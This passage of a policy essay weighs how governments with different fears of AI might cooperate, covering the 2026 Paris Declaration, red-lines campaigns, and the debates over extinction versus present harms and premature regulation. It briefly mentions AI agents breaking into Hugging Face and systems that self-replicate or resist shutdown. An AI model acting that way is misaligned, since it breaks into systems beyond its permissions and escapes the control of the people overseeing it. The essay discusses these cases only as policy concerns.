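The states could also trade concessions by adopting identity checks and the training limit together. State A would gain 22 and State B would gain 26.5, although each dislikes half of the deal. The Helsinki Final Act was a bargain of this kind, which exchanged human rights promises for recognised borders. But each state in such a trade would be tempted to neglect the half it dislikes, so a trade needs better verification than an agreement on incident reporting does.

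The example leaves out that a training limit would hurt the leading state more than the one behind it, and that a rival could pull ahead by ignoring it. Reporting could also expose military or commercial secrets. If that raised the cost of reporting above 11 for either state, even the easy deal would fail.

Governments can also prepare for a limit without adopting one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask it to slow anything yet. State A might support this effort in case its view changes, but it might also suspect that governments would use the tools soon after developing them.

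### A real agreement between different fears

Nine governments and nine companies signed a text in Paris on 9 November 2026 that looks much like the deal in the example. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and five smaller companies. The signatories named both dangers: "dangerous misuse" in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control".

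The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, although they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but nobody promised to limit training.

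The leaders who called for human control of AI in September did not mention shutdown. The developers went further and committed to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This commitment does not cover copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

This fits the prediction that measures useful against both dangers come first, but only weakly confirms it. The companies helped make the promises and would probably have resisted a training limit whatever the governments feared. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, so the text does not show what rivals with different fears would accept from one another. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) thought the text was too weak to be effective.

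### Do vague words hide disagreement?

Vague wording at Bletchley hid a disagreement between delegates who feared extinction and others who saw a series of manageable security problems. The example of the two states suggests that such a disagreement matters only when it affects what governments would do. Two governments can run the same tests for different reasons without harm, but if one thinks "managing the risk" means limiting training and the other thinks it means checking users' identities, they have only put off the dispute.

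"Safety" can mean different things in Washington and Beijing. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 Chinese standard that warns companies about models that can deceive people or replicate themselves, a warning that many Western researchers would endorse. The same standard counts content that "violates core Socialist values" as a security risk. American officials could agree to share tests for self-replication with China, but they could hardly help to test whether a chatbot criticises the Communist Party. An agreement to cooperate on "AI safety" lets the two governments put off deciding which risks it covers, but they would have to decide before they could agree on a list of tests.

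Stix and Maas add that these agreements can be brittle. People who have never discussed where their views diverge don't know which future question will split them. They may also settle for a policy both sides can tolerate when a longer argument would have led them to a better one. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. By that standard, the Seoul ministers' statement was a better incompletely theorised agreement than the Bletchley Declaration.

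### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. They complained that he had shut out the people most affected by AI and focused on distant risks, when employers were already using algorithms to decide whom to hire and fire.

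The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, accepted in London on the summit's first day that AI could help people make biological weapons and might endanger humanity's existence. But she also described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" Harris was using "existential" in a different sense from researchers. She was talking about which harms deserve a government's attention, so better forecasts of extinction would not settle the question.

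Talking about one danger from AI does not seem to reduce the public's concern about others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about bias or false information.

Governments are different because officials have limited budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias, which is a clear case of displacement, although another part of government could have taken over the work. At the summits, broader concerns displaced extreme risk instead.

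Some of the best-known people on each side have since signed the same statement, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. They include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn of extinction, and Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who are better known for work on AI's social effects. The signatories asked for a broader definition of AI safety that includes its "social, political, and economic impact", and listed surveillance and data centres' use of water alongside nuclear and biological risks. This shows that the two concerns are compatible, but such a broad list does not help a minister who can fund work on only some of these problems.

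### Does alarm lead to premature regulation?

Sceptics think governments that declare an emergency will regulate before they understand the problem. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause, AI had spread widely, "yet humans are still around", and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but the letter's signatories mostly warned about systems more capable than those of 2023. The commentary also appeared in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

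Others distrust the people raising the alarm. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public and not long after investors had valued it at nearly $1 trillion. To sceptics, such warnings look like business strategy. A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, but the profit motive is a good reason for governments to want evidence that does not come from the companies, which shared testing would provide.

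The worry is more convincing when applied to technical rules that governments write too soon. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so any such threshold will become outdated. The EU's legislators foresaw this and let the European Commission change the threshold.

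Extinction is irreversible, so governments have a reason to err on the side of caution. But bad rules also harm people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that AI could have helped discover, and they can be hard to remove because officials rarely give up powers quickly. A halt to training carries a large risk of such harm, so it needs much stronger evidence than a requirement to report incidents, which carries little.

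### Do declarations take the place of binding rules?

Campaigners for binding rules have generally welcomed declarations but complained that they are not enough. In May 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* observed that the leaders of most advanced AI efforts now agreed that AI could pose an existential risk, but that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". The institute wanted audits before large training runs and approval before release, with the burden of proof on developers.

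In September 2025 CeSIA and another non-profit group, The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit at all. The organisers' examples include systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without human permission, and systems that cannot be switched off immediately if people lose control of them. They proposed a treaty with a list of prohibitions, an audit system and an independent body to oversee it.

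Less than four weeks before the signatories' deadline of the end of 2026, governments have not agreed on such a treaty. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial lines in New Delhi, but the final text included none. In *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), Semafor had already judged it unlikely that the United States or China would slow down to adopt them.

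The campaign for binding rules does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. So it also began by asking people to agree that limits are necessary before they agree what the limits are. It has made some progress since then. Its organisers say that participants in six workshops across five countries independently arrived at the same six areas of concern, which range from loss of control to children's safety. The organisers are less careful when they cite precedents. Besides the Montreal Protocol, they cite the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning, which they say established a "crucial global norm", although fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it.

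Aguirre responded to the speeches and the Call for Control of September 2026 by demanding licensing, legal liability (including criminal liability for executives), a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a ban from a country's market for companies that fail basic safety requirements. Four days later, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

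Most of Aguirre's demands do not require an international agreement. A country can license AI models, make companies liable and close its market on its own. A small country that did so would mostly inconvenience its own citizens, but the EU is large enough for companies to care. A halt to self-improving AI does require an agreement, because it has to apply wherever the developers are. Anthropic itself concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading labs "in multiple countries" to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

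Declarations could delay such rules if leaders get credit for signing and then feel less pressure to legislate. Showing that this has happened would require a law that was making progress before a summit and stalled because of it. Britain has not legislated, but it had no bill in progress before Bletchley. The EU and California have both passed laws since then, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that declarations replace laws.

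OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the call for red lines, later proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but thinks that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them". That is true of a limit on training, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. It is much less true of incident reporting, which puts little burden on a company and is useful to it even if some of its rivals don't report.

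### Facts and priorities

Some of these disputes are about facts, so evidence could narrow them. Others are about priorities and could continue indefinitely even among people who accept the same evidence.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What might narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a permanent loss of control? | Fact | Shared tests and incident reports |
| Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms? | Fact | Surveys, and records of what governments spend |
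| Would a training limit just let a rival take the lead? | Fact | Evidence on whether inspectors could detect cheating |
| How much should a small chance of extinction count against certain harm today? | Priority | Public debate and elections |
| How much proof should a government need before it restricts a company? | Mostly priority | Clearer evidence about the cost of each mistake |
| Should safety or wider access to AI come first? | Priority | Bargaining |

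Reporting and testing are therefore also useful because they can change State A's estimate of the danger it had dismissed. If that estimate rises from 10 to 30, a training limit becomes possible. They could equally convince State B that it had worried too much, so a government that supports testing only because it expects to be proved right may be disappointed.

Evidence will not settle every factual dispute quickly, because people also disagree about what counts as evidence. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of today's systems are small-scale versions of the problems that more advanced AI would cause. Two governments could read the same report on the Hugging Face break-in and disagree about whether it showed an early loss of control or a badly configured test.

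Governments that disagree about priorities need to bargain. In the UN consultations that Tanner and colleagues describe, governments put help with developing and using AI ahead of safety. A government can believe every warning in the panel's report and still make that choice if it has no frontier developer to restrain and its citizens need doctors and teachers now. Richer countries that want its support for limits may have to offer computing power or training in return. In 1990, richer countries created a fund to help developing countries give up CFCs, and China and India, which had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, joined within two years.
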